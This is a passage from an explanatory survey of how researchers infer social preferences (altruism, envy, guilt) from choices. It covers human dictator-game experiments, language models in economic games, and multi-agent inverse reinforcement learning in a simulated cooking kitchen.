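A third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other player, and about one in nine had a negative weight on themselves. Stanley and colleagues take this as a sign that malice is more common than earlier work suggested. They accept that some of the apparent malice may be strategic, since punishing someone can benefit you if you will meet again, but point out that nobody gains strategically by lowering their own payoff. But haste and inattention could produce both results. The average weight on the other player was close to zero, so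 a modest error could easily make a slightly kind student look slightly malicious.

Guilt was stronger than envy in 68% of the choosers. If we ignore the exponents, a chooser with the average weights who has 5 while the other player has 1 would agree to a split of 4 for her and 3 for him. Her utility falls by 0.68 from losing 1 unit, but rises by 0.10 from his 2 extra units and by 0.78 because her lead shrinks from 4 to 1. Starting from 3 each, she would refuse to move to 2 for her and 5 for him, although this also takes 1 from her and gives him 2. An observer that assumed a single welfare weight would put it above 0.5 after the first choice and below 0.5 after the second. Stanley and colleagues suggest that guilt here might be better described as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

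The students instead expected others to mind being behind but not to mind being ahead. Someone who believes this and sees a player give up part of her lead will probably conclude that she is generally kind, and then be surprised when she does nothing for a player who is level with her. The students also didn't seem to assume that others were like them, since none of their own weights correlated significantly with the weights they expected in others. With only 73 students, though, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation.

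### The older models

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of inequality aversion in 1999. It subtracts one amount from the chooser's own payoff for being behind (envy) and another for being ahead (guilt). It assumes envy is at least as strong as guilt, and has no separate term for altruism. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller proposed a model that divides a fixed total weight between the two players' payoffs and raises both payoffs to the same exponent. That same year, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which the weight on the other person's payoff depends on whether the chooser is ahead.

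Stanley and colleagues included versions of all three among their 526 functions. Andreoni and Miller's came 255th, Charness and Rabin's 268th, and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd. Of the 17 features, exponents improved the fit most, by nearly three times as much on average as either an altruism term or separate weights for envy and guilt. Only Andreoni and Miller's function has an exponent, and it did best of the three. The rankings therefore don't show that these economists were wrong about the main social motives. No single function suited every student, and about half were better described by a different one, which measured payoffs from a midpoint of 3 and, like Freeman's proposal, weighted gains and losses separately.

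The finding on guilt challenges Fehr and Schmidt more directly. To check that it did not come from the complexity of the winning function, Stanley and colleagues compared two simple agents, one with envy three times as strong as guilt and one with the reverse. The guilty agent fitted the students' choices better when both agents gave a high weight to their own payoff and a low weight to the other player's, as most students did. The envious agent fitted better when self-interest was low and altruism was high. So an estimate of envy or guilt depends on how much altruism the model allows for, and a model that allows for none may be wrong about which of the two is stronger.

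The choice of games matters too. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes six dictator games that Charness and Rabin used, each a choice between two ways of dividing money with a passive recipient. With only six games, an observer has far fewer chances to see a case where two motives would lead to different choices. The result on guilt fits the general idea of Charness and Rabin's model, that people give more weight to someone who is worse off.

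### What the game leaves in

The other player could not respond within a round, but the students knew how likely they were to meet again, and each could see what the other had chosen. Someone who gave up part of a lead may have been trying to avoid revenge. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of meeting again probably made many choosers more cooperative. They argue that their guilt result corrects an error in older designs, but some of what they measured as guilt may be prudence. Repeating the experiment with players who never meet twice would show how much.

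Being observed can have a similar effect even if the players never meet again. Suppose a woman chooses between 5/1 and 3/3. The even split costs her 2 units. If she gives the other player's payoff a weight of 1.5, she gains 3 from his 2 extra units, and at β = 1 she takes the even split 73% of the time. If she doesn't care about his payoff, but looking fair is worth 3 units to her, she also takes it 73% of the time. When nobody can see her choice, she still takes the even split 73% of the time if she cares about his payoff, but only 12% of the time if she just wants to look fair.

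Even in private, she still wants to think well of herself. To test for that, the observer could let her decide whether to find out what the other player will get before she chooses. If she cares about him, she will want to know, but if she only wants to feel fair, she may prefer not to. Stanley and colleagues cite 2007 experiments by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, who concluded that some of the apparent preference for fairness is an illusion.

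The students also had little at stake, since they earned course credit and their payoffs were points. A student who would give a stranger 2 points might not give him £200. Students might also treat people they know differently, and one who ignored a stranger's points might give up a great deal for her sister. Stanley and colleagues say that the nine-to-one ratio describes only how people treat anonymous strangers and doesn't show how they treat people they know.

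The last limit applies to any study of this kind. An observer can find only the motives that the utility function has terms for, and attributes the effects of any others to those terms. Suppose an observer fits Fehr and Schmidt's function to the first dictator with the £10 pot, who gave the recipient's money a weight of 0.6. The observer will estimate a guilt of 0.3 and fit her gifts perfectly, but will predict that she has no reason to choose 3/5 over 3/3, although she would value it 1.2 units more. The winning function of Stanley and colleagues has terms for altruism, envy and guilt, but none for revenge. If a student takes points from someone who took points from her, an observer using this function can only attribute her choice to malice, envy or noise.

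### Welfare weights for language models

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar choices in *What Do LLMs Want?* and found that most models favoured equal splits in dictator-style games. Fitting Fehr and Schmidt's function to the choices suggested that the models were more averse to inequality than people usually are. But the models could shift towards self-interest when the researchers hid the social context by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, as Investment Executive reported.

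These games asked a model to divide a given amount of money, so they share the weakness of the £10 pot. Comparisons with people also depend on which human estimates one trusts. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a guilt of 0.54 for one of Google's Gemma models in the ultimatum game. The model accepted any positive offer, which suggests little envy. The paper calls having more guilt than envy the reverse of the usual human pattern, but Stanley and colleagues found the same order in their students.

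*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a more thorough test, using Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 15 sets of one-off choices about money or the environment, most of them taken from earlier research. It also played three games of up to five rounds, in which its own payoff, its partner's payoff and the environment could pull in different directions. The researchers estimated the weights together with other influences on the choices, such as how far ahead a model planned and whether it tended to repeat itself. Otherwise, they could have mistaken poor planning for selfishness.

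In the one-off choices, all three models weighted the partner's payoff about as heavily as their own, a welfare weight of about 1. In the games, the estimated weight was close to zero. In one of the games, each player chooses how many tokens to put into a shared fund. Suppose each token a player puts in leaves her 0.6 worse off and her partner 0.8 better off. A model with a weight of 1 would put in its tokens, while one with a weight of 0 would keep them. Developers could thus measure generous weights in a one-off test of an assistant, yet see very little generosity when it negotiated or shared resources.

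Strategy over several rounds does not fully explain the difference. When Abels and colleagues looked only at the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models still took higher payoffs for themselves than the weights from the one-off choices predicted.

The method can detect concern for the partner in these games when the models act on it. The partner's estimated share of the weight on payoffs averaged 0.93 when the researchers told the models to care only about the partner's payoff, and 0.05 when they told the models to care only about their own. Parameters estimated in one game also helped predict choices in the others. So the low weights in the games probably reflect how these models actually play when nobody tells them what to value.

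These results don't show why the models play this way. In the games, the prompt stated the rule the model's partner followed, such as copying the model's previous move. A model might give no weight to a partner's tokens when the partner behaves like a simple program, but still give weight to a person's money. The one-off choices may also resemble published experiments in the models' training data, where equal splits are a familiar answer. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that reasoning models gave away more in the dictator game when the researchers induced sadness.

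The utility function of Abels and colleagues does not allow a negative weight on the partner's payoff, so it cannot represent malice directly. It also uses one weight for inequality in either direction. The estimated weight was close to zero, but a model that disliked being ahead and did not mind being behind could look less averse to inequality than it was. We could learn more by repeating the games with separate weights for envy at being behind and guilt at being ahead, and by telling the model in half of them that a real person will receive the partner's tokens.

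## Three cooks in a simulated kitchen

In the money games, the observer could see what every option was worth to each player. Usually it has to infer that too. If a cook passes a colleague a tomato, she may care about him, or she may want the soup for reasons of her own. We can't tell which without knowing how much each of them values the soup.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) ask when an observer can infer from behaviour both what each agent wants for itself and how much weight it gives to the others. They argue that watching the same agents with different partners can be enough. They test this on random games and in a small simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two of three cooks work each shift. We can call the cooks Della, Colin and Boris. Della gets a reward for delivering soup, Colin for cooking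 it, and Boris for both.

### Inferring rewards when several agents act

The kitchen is a Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has its own reward function. A state records where the two cooks are, what each is carrying, and whether the pot is empty or ready, which gives 3,420 states. Each cook has five actions, which are moving in one of four directions and using whatever is nearby.

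In such a game, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, so multi-agent IRL needs an assumption about how the agents' policies relate to each other. Much of the earlier work assumed that the agents either share one goal or are pure opponents, which fixes in advance how much they care about each other.

Researchers also often assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that seeing one Nash equilibrium reveals little about the rewards. In its example, two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare, and the observer sees both hunt the stag. It can infer that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other still hunts the stag. But it can't tell what they would have got if both had hunted hares, which could be −1 each,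 −10 each, or any other amount. If it guesses wrongly, its predictions may be quite wrong once one hunter changes his mind.

Villin and Dimitrakakis, like Freihaut and Ramponi, use the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a QRE, every agent follows the softmax rule, with the value of each action averaged over what the other agents actually do. The observer can then estimate differences in value from how often each action occurs, as with a single softmax agent. A Nash equilibrium rarely allows this.

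Both papers also say that a given set of rewards has only one QRE. That is true when one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in general. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. At β = 4, there are three QREs: each cook keeps left 98% of the time, each keeps right 98% of the time, or each chooses at random. Having several QREs does no harm when the observer works backwards from the frequencies to the rewards, since the softmax equation holds in all three. But a method that works forwards from the rewards may predict that the cooks keep left when they have settled on the right.

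### How concern enters the rewards

In a group of n agents, each agent i pursues

own reward of i + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × the sum of the others' own rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis call λ the agent's altruism level. With two agents, it equals the welfare weight. In a larger group, the agent divides it equally among the others, so an agent with a level of 1 and two colleagues gives each colleague a weight of one half. If every agent in a group of n has a level of −1, their combined rewards add up to zero and they are pure opponents. If every level is n − 1, they all want the same thing. As in Russell's model, the altruism level applies only to the others' own rewards.

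Dividing by n − 1 matters if the groups differ in size. A cook who gives every colleague a weight of 0.5 has a level of 0.5 in a pair and 2 in a team of five. An observer that assumed the same level in both groups would expect her concern for each colleague to shrink as the team grew.

The model assumes that agents know each other's own rewards, which rules out mistakes like Alice's about the surprise party. It also assumes that each agent's altruism level stays the same whoever it works with, and that all agents have the same β. Each agent's own reward depends only on the state and that agent's action. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this doesn't limit the model, because we can write any joint effect into the state.

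Under that last assumption, an agent's concern can show only when its action changes the situation another agent will face. Suppose Colin is standing in front of the pot and Boris is waiting with a tomato. If Colin steps aside, he loses 0.2, and Boris can cook at the next step, which is worth 1 to him. Boris can't cook during the current step whatever Colin does, so Boris's current reward doesn't affect the comparison. With a welfare weight of w and a discount factor of 0.9, stepping aside is worth 0.9w − 0.2 to Colin. At β = 4, he steps aside 73% of the time if his weight is 0.5, 31% if it is 0, and 15% if it is −0.25.

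If Colin ignored the future, he would step aside equally often whatever his weight. To describe the dictator game in this model, we would need two steps, with the giver handing over the money in the first and the recipient benefiting from it in the second. An observer who doesn't know how far ahead Colin looks could also mistake patience for kindness, because a weight of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same 73% as a weight of 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.5.

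### Why one pair is not enough

Watching one pair of cooks gives the observer eight independent numbers per state, four from each cook's policy. But the observer wants to infer ten own rewards per state, one for each action of each cook, plus one weight for each cook.

Even if the observer knew the weights, it could not uniquely determine the cooks' own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one group's behaviour leaves the same ambiguity as a single agent's. We can still add terms to the rewards that are built from any function h of the state and cancel along every path, which is known as reward shaping.

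When the weights are unknown, a liking for certain situations can explain the same behavior as concern for others. Suppose Colin doesn't care about Boris, but gets a reward of 0.5 himself whenever the pot is free. Stepping aside is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 to him, the same as when he had a weight of 0.5. We could match any other weight by giving Colin a suitable liking for situations that are good for Boris.

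Now put Colin with Della, who is also holding a tomato but gets nothing for cooking. (To keep the sums short, this leaves out any soup she might deliver later.)

| Why Colin steps aside | With Boris | With Della |
|---|---|---|
| He gives his partner's reward a weight of 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| He likes the pot to be free | 73% | 73% |

If he steps aside for Boris and not for Della, he probably isn't doing it for the sake of the pot.

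### What a second partner adds

Villin and Dimitrakakis state a general theorem that an observer can determine each agent's altruism level exactly, and each agent's own reward up to a constant, if the observer sees every agent in two different groups and the two groups lead to sufficiently different dynamics.

The constant never affects Colin's choices, so an assistant couldn't infer from them whether he enjoyed his work in general. That would matter if its goal were to help whichever cook was worst off.

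A few groups can be enough. If four agents work in threes, the observer can watch just agents 1, 2 and 3, then 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4. In the kitchen, three pairs give each cook two partners. The observer then has 24 numbers per state from six policies, and has to infer only 15 own rewards per state and three weights. The extra numbers help only if they add information, so the theorem needs a condition on the dynamics.

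To see what the condition does, suppose we try to shape Colin's rewards with a function h that is 1 when soup is ready and 0 otherwise. Colin is waiting beside an empty pot. With Boris there, soup will be ready at the next step 60% of the time, and with Della 10%. To leave Colin's behaviour unchanged, we must add the discounted expected value of h at the next step to his reward for waiting. That value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with Boris and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with Della. Colin's own reward for waiting in that state must be the same with either partner, so we can't add both amounts.

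A different h for each partner might still work. The condition excludes this by requiring that only pairs of constant functions work. Equivalently, if we stack the transition probabilities for both groups into a matrix with two columns per state, its rank must be one less than the number of columns. For the kitchen, the matrix would have 6,840 columns and need a rank of 6,839. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) had already proved the same condition for agents acting alone in two environments, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Villin and Dimitrakakis in effect treat Colin's partner as part of his environment, so changing his partner changes his environment.

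The condition fails if Boris and Della behave identically around Colin. It also fails if some part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, and Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments can fix this. If the state of the kitchen included the weather, for example, we could never learn how much Colin likes rain. That alone need not distort the estimate of his weight, since none of the cooks can affect the weather.

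The proof is based on what would have to be true if the observer got a weight wrong. If the observer gives Colin a weight of 0.25 when the correct value is 0.5, something else must make up for the missing concern.

Colin's expected future gains can't make up for the missing concern, because the condition on the dynamics allows those expectations to shift only by a constant, whereas the missing concern is larger in some states than in others. His own liking for situations that suit Boris can't either, because it would produce the wrong behavior when he is with Della. Halving the weight and making cooking worth 2 to Boris instead of 1 would leave the effect on Colin unchanged, but Boris would then choose more consistently than he does. Suppose Boris can cook, which is worth 1 to him, or do another job worth 0.75. At β = 4 he cooks 73% of the time, but doubling both values would raise that to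 88%.

The proof assumes that the others' expected rewards vary from state to state. If Boris were equally well off in every state, Colin's actions couldn't affect him, and watching Colin wouldn't reveal how much weight he gives Boris's rewards. The proof also rules out the possible compensations one at a time, although the observer might combine them. The count of 24 numbers against 15 suggests there is usually little room for such a combination, but doesn't prove there is none.

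### When some people choose more carefully than others

The argument about Boris depends on the observer knowing how noisy his choices are. Villin and Dimitrakakis begin their proof by dividing the logarithm of every agent's choice probabilities by the same known β. Suppose the observer assumes β = 4 for both Colin and Boris, which is correct for Colin, but Boris is twice as consistent, with β = 8. Boris now cooks 88% of the time with his ordinary rewards, and the observer concludes that cooking is worth 2 to him.

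Colin steps aside for Boris 73% of the time. The observer infers that stepping aside is worth 0.25 to Colin, so 0.9 × w × 2 − 0.2 = 0.25, and w = 0.25. Colin's real weight is 0.5, so the observer underestimates by half how much he cares about Boris. It also overestimates how much Boris cares about Colin. If Boris gives Colin a weight of 0.5, the observer doubles everything in Boris's combined reward but measures Colin's rewards correctly, so it reports a weight of 1.

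An error about the noise that all the cooks share would not distort the weights in this way. If all three cooks were twice as consistent as the observer thought, all their rewards would look twice as large, but the weights would still be correct. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows for zero-sum games that a wrong assumption about shared noise changes the size of the inferred rewards but not their relative importance.

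The theorem's assumption that Colin gives everyone the same weight is a second safeguard against unequal noise. If Della is as consistent as the observer thinks, Colin's behaviour with her implies a weight of 0.5, while his behaviour with Boris implies 0.25. No single weight fits both, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. With three cooks working in pairs, a simple rescaling of rewards and weights can't mask unequal noise as long as at least two of the cooks give their partners a positive or negative weight.

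The safeguard fails if we let people care about some colleagues more than others, because weights of 0.25 for Boris and 0.5 for Della would then look like a preference for Della. It also fails if Boris and Della are both purely selfish and twice as consistent as the observer assumes. A weight of 0.25 then fits Colin's behaviour with each of them perfectly, so the observer gets the wrong answer even after watching every pair.

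So we rely on the assumption of equal noise when we compare how much different people matter to Colin. If we instead assume that they matter equally to him, we can drop the equal-noise assumption only in some cases. Neither assumption describes people well, since most of us care more about some people than others, and Xing's experiment with tilted bars gave evidence against a single β for everyone.

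### Two ways to estimate the weights

The theorem applies to an observer that knows the policies exactly. When observations are limited, Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayes' rule. They start with a uniform prior on the altruism levels, a bell-shaped prior on the quantities that determine the own rewards, and a prior on β, which the observer averages over.

Their direct method proposes a complete set of own rewards and weights, computes the QRE for each group, and calculates how probable the observed actions would be. It then adjusts the proposal to make those actions more probable, adding some random noise so that it explores a range of explanations instead of settling on one. Computing equilibria repeatedly is slow, and the direct method took about 100 minutes on average in the main test.

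The other method works in two steps and took about six minutes. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions, without considering rewards. It then looks for rewards and weights under which those policies would be nearly optimal. Each candidate set of rewards and weights has a gap, which measures how far the policies fall short of optimal. The candidate's plausibility is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by exp(−c × gap), where c sets how strict the observer is.

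Villin and Dimitrakakis try two definitions of the gap. The first is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. The second totals the differences between each agent's choices and the softmax rule, given what its partners actually do, and uses the largest total. Suppose Colin steps aside 73% of the time in some state. A candidate that predicts 73% adds nothing to the second gap, while one that predicts 50% adds 0.11. If c is 20, that difference alone makes the 50% candidate about a ninth as plausible as the other.

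Villin and Dimitrakakis present the two-step method as free of the assumption that agents play a QRE. Agents may depart from the QRE, but the softmax gap still uses it as the standard from which they depart. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their gaps may not capture human irrationality. Another advantage over the direct method is that the two-step method checks responses to the observed policies, so researchers can use it without having to predict which of several equilibria the agents will settle on.

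### Random games

The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states, three players and five actions. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. Their altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5, and their own rewards were all 0 or 1. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split evenly among the four groups. The table gives the average squared error in the altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

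| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, softmax gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Two steps, gap based on possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |

With the softmax gap, seeing four groups instead of one reduced the error to about a fifteenth, even though the total length of the recordings was no greater. Villin and Dimitrakakis also adapted two existing methods to the same reward formula but ran them on only one group, where they scored 0.855 and 3.313.

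These scores make the observer's guesses seem more accurate than they are. If random guessing means choosing a level uniformly between −5 and 5, an observer that always answered 0 would score 0.5. A score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, and 0.352 to one of about 2.4. An error of 0.6 is small on a scale from −5 to 5, but it could make a cook with a weight of 0.5 appear indifferent or slightly malicious.

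The direct method's score of 0.059 with a single group is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows own rewards to be any size, whereas both methods restrict them to between 0 and 1. In a state where one action is really worth 0 and another 1, the observer can't raise or lower all of Colin's rewards to make up for a wrong weight, because one of them would fall outside that range. The restriction probably rules out many of the false explanations that a second group would otherwise have to. It works well in games whose real rewards are all 0 or 1, but may work less well with people whose likes and dislikes vary in strength.

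Villin and Dimitrakakis also found that the results depended heavily on the prior over the agents' own rewards. When the prior was nearly uniform, the estimates of those rewards were no better than random guesses. When it was too narrow, both methods again did poorly. The estimates also got worse when the agents chose almost at random or almost always chose the best available option.

The direct method was less reliable in a second set of games, with four players drawn from six agents. Its errors grew as it received more recordings, perhaps because fitting equilibria to more data is harder. Using as few as five groups helped considerably. Adding more groups gave the observer new information about the agents but left fewer recordings of each group.

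All the recorded agents played a QRE with the same β, and their own rewards were on the same scale. So these tests don't show what happens when some agents are more consistent than others, or when their mistakes don't follow the softmax rule.

### An AI partner in the kitchen

All three cooks were selfish or slightly antisocial, with weights between −0.25 and 0. The observer received 1,000 recordings, either all of Della and Boris or divided among the three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced Della or Boris with an AI partner. The partner pursued the replaced cook's inferred own reward plus a chosen weight times the remaining cook's inferred own reward.

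The cook who stayed pursued only their own real reward. In the conference version, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) varied the partner's weight from −8 to 8 to test whether the partner could help or obstruct as much as they intended. They compared this partner with an ideal one that knew the real rewards.

| How the observer learned | Error in weights | Error in own rewards | Error in how well the other cook did |
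|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps with the softmax gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two steps with the softmax gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an existing method, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three pairs, the other cook did about as well as with the ideal partner at every weight. The observer could build a kind partner without having seen any kindness, because it had learned what each cook wanted. Copying the recorded behaviour gave an error of 0.548 in how well the other cook did, because the recordings contained only selfish and antisocial behaviour.

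The results for the weights are weaker evidence. If random guessing again means choosing between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 means a typical miss of about 0.26, as wide as the range of real weights in this test. An observer that always answered 0 would have a lower error, about 0.0025. The AI partner didn't need accurate weights, because the designers chose its weight. The test therefore shows that the observer learned the cooks' own rewards well, but not that it could tell a selfish cook from a slightly spiteful one.

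MAMQL produced the most worrying result. As Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the weight that the partner gave to the other cook, that cook did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was trying harder to give the cook something the cook didn't want.

Suppose Colin often goes to the pot because he wants to cook. An observer that has seen him with only one partner might infer that he enjoys standing beside the pot. An AI partner can either pass him a tomato or block his way so that he stays by the pot. Passing the tomato is worth 0.3 to the partner itself, and blocking him is worth nothing. The observer estimates that Colin would gain 0.4 from the tomato and 0.6 from staying by the pot, but he would actually gain 1 from the tomato and lose 1 from being blocked.

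If the partner gives Colin a weight of 1, passing the tomato scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and blocking him scores 0.6, so it passes the tomato. If the designers raise the weight to 2, passing the tomato scores 1.1 and blocking scores 1.2. The partner now gets in Colin's way because it gives more weight to what it thinks he wants. Designers who saw Colin struggling might raise the weight further, which would increase blocking's lead.

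The comparison with MAMQL is not entirely fair, because MAMQL was given data from only one pair and Villin and Dimitrakakis did not extend it to use more. It is fairer to compare their own method with one pair and with three pairs. Its error in how well the other cook did was still thirteen times as large with one pair.

### Choosing what to watch

Villin and Dimitrakakis say the model's two main limits are that altruism doesn't depend on context and that agents know each other's preferences perfectly. They suggest making an agent's altruism depend on the situation and on what has happened so far. A cook might then help a colleague who had helped him, whereas the current model has to give the colleague the same weight whether or not he had helped. They also want to extend the method to agents that are still learning.

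Nobody chose the groups in their experiments. An observer could choose the most informative groups, but an employer who rearranged shifts to do this would also change people's working lives. Checking the condition on the dynamics is also difficult when agents are imperfect and their noise is unknown. The kitchen was the largest that fitted into the computer's memory for this kind of inference. Two cooks with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while four have 625, and Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the observations needed for multi-agent IRL grows in proportion to the number of joint actions.

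Later work tackles the same difficulty by changing how one partner behaves, which may be easier than changing who works with whom. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds by the softmax rule. They prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy is not enough to choose a good policy for the leader, even with unlimited data.

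For example, suppose a ranger spends half his days by the river and half in the hills, and a poacher has to set his traps without knowing where the ranger is that day. River traps might be worth 4 to the poacher when the ranger is in the hills and nothing when he is at the river, or they might be worth 2 wherever the ranger is. Both average 2, so the poacher sets the same traps in either case. If the ranger then moves to the river for good, river traps become worthless in the first case but are still worth 2 in the second. The ranger could have found out which case was true by spending more time at the river for a while and watching whether the poacher's trapping changed.

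Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses such experiments. After each response, the leader picks the policy it expects to be most informative about the follower's rewards. The loss from acting on the estimates falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes four times as many interactions. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. However, guaranteeing this rate requires a preliminary phase whose length grows exponentially with how consistently the follower chooses and how large its rewards can be. In a simulated anti-poaching game, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including some that started with more information.

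An AI cook could use the same approach without asking anyone to change shifts. It could leave the pot free on some days and occupy it on others, and see how Colin's behaviour changed. But Bergerault and colleagues infer the follower's total reward and don't divide it into self-interest and concern for others. To learn whether Colin cares about his partner, the AI would also have to vary how much the partner could gain, and Colin would have to know about those changes.

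An observer that can't intervene can still report how much remains uncertain. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour when the data don't determine a single answer. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, looks for one representative set of rewards without claiming that it is the true one. For an assistant, the whole set would be more useful. If Colin's behaviour fits any weight between −0.2 and 0.6, a single representative weight of 0.2 would hide that he might be spiteful, and the assistant should not assume he is kind.

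## Learning concern for others from people playing helping games

Della, Colin and Boris were programs whose rewards the researchers chose. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded real people playing a version of the same cooking game and used IRL to turn their play into reward functions for AI agents. They wanted to know whether an AI could learn how helpful a particular group of people is by watching them. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) described the game and the first agents in a preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, but had not yet tested the agents in a different kind of task.

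### What the players did

Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soup in her half of a kitchen, and earned 10 points for every bowl she delivered. A soup took three onions. The player, on the left, had onions close to her stove, while the chef on the right had to walk much further for them. The player could save the other chef a trip by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from her own cooking. Their scores were separate, so she earned nothing by helping. The other chef was a program that called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, though the players didn't know it was a program.

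The players were 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

In the second round, everyone moved to the harder side, where the program helped only half of them. In the third round, they moved back. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions as in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before. The difference between the cultural groups was statistically significant only in the first round, so an AI that learned from a later round might have found a smaller difference.

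### From play to reward

The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it on the bridge or in her own pot. Only 476 of them, or 16%, ended at the bridge. One AI learned from the Latino players' recordings and another from the White players'. For comparison, a third learned only from recordings in which players shared the onion, and a fourth only from those in which they kept it.

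A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of the game, using 18 numbers that described things like the agent's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. At each training step, the program found a policy that did well under the current rewards. It then raised the reward for situations the players reached more often than the policy did, and lowered it for those they reached less often. The table shows the rewards for three features after training, scaled so that the largest is 1.

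| Feature | Learned from White players | Learned from Latino players |
|---|---|---|
| Onions in the agent's own pot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An onion on the bridge | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| The other chef holding an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |

In their preprint, Oliveira and colleagues compared the four AIs by a sharing ratio, the average reward on the way to the bridge divided by the average reward on the way to the pot. They reported a ratio of 0.43 for the AI that learned from kept onions, 0.45 for the White players' AI, 0.65 for the Latino players' AI and 0.78 for the AI that learned from shared onions.

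The AIs were therefore in the right order. But the ratio describes the learned rewards, not how often an agent shares, so it can't show that each AI helped as much as its group. The White players' AI scored almost the same as the one that had never seen anyone share, although White players did share some onions.

The order stayed the same in six new kitchens. In one of them, helping took more steps than cooking, yet the Latino players' AI had its highest ratio there, 0.81. We would expect someone who weighed the other chef's gain against her own lost time to find helping less attractive in that kitchen. The ratio may not reflect the lost time because it averages the reward over each path's steps, however long the path is.

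### Rewarding the help or the other chef's welfare

The network of Oliveira and colleagues has no explicit welfare weight, unlike the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, and it never estimates what the other chef wants. It rewards an onion on the bridge, which is the immediate result of helping. It also rewards an onion in the other chef's hands, which is closer to his welfare, though the soup has not yet been made.

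Suppose the time an AI spends passing something across the bridge lowers its reward by 0.2, and a useful item is worth 1 to the other chef. The first AI gives the other chef's reward a welfare weight of 0.4. The second gets 0.38 for putting an onion on the bridge, and the third gets 0.27 when the other chef picks one up. The table shows what each AI gains by passing him something.

| Situation | Welfare weight | Reward for an onion on the bridge | Reward for an onion in his hands |
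|---|---|---|---|
| He needs an onion | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| His stove has broken, but he still picks up the onion | −0.20 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| He needs a bowl | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

All three AIs help in an ordinary round, but only the one with a welfare weight stops sending onions when the stove breaks or passes him a bowl when he needs one.

The players' recordings could not easily have shown which AI the players resembled. Each recording stops when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can use it. Players who cared about the other chef's score might also have stopped sharing in the last few seconds of a round, when an onion is useless to him. But the network could not learn this, because the 18 numbers don't include the time left.

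The learned rewards could even work against the other chef. They are attached to situations, so an agent keeps collecting them for as long as the situation lasts. If the rewards are taken at face value, the Latino players' AI gets 0.38 at every step while an onion lies on the bridge, but only 0.27 while the other chef holds it. The AI would therefore get more reward if he left the onion where it was. The network combines its features in more complicated ways, so the AI may not behave like this, but a reward for his soup would remove the risk.

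### Giving away money

The last test used money instead of onions. The AI started with 5 units and another agent with 2, and both had to spend 1 or 2 units at every step. The AI received 5, 10 or 15 units every few steps, while the other agent received only 2, so it soon ran out unless the AI gave it something. At each of 100 steps, the AI could keep its money or give away 1 unit.

The researchers translated the rewards by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", still worth 1. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.27 to the Latino players' AI and 0.08 to the White players' AI. They left out the reward for an onion on the bridge and added a penalty of 1 whenever the AI's own money ran out.

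This translation produced something close to a welfare weight, since the AI now valued the other agent having money 0.27 or 0.08 times as much as having money itself. The Latino players' AI gave more often. Both AIs tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had nothing. That sensitivity to need probably comes more from the researchers than from the players, because the researchers counted an agent as having money whenever it had more than zero. Under that definition, giving to an agent that already has money can only help by keeping it from running out later.

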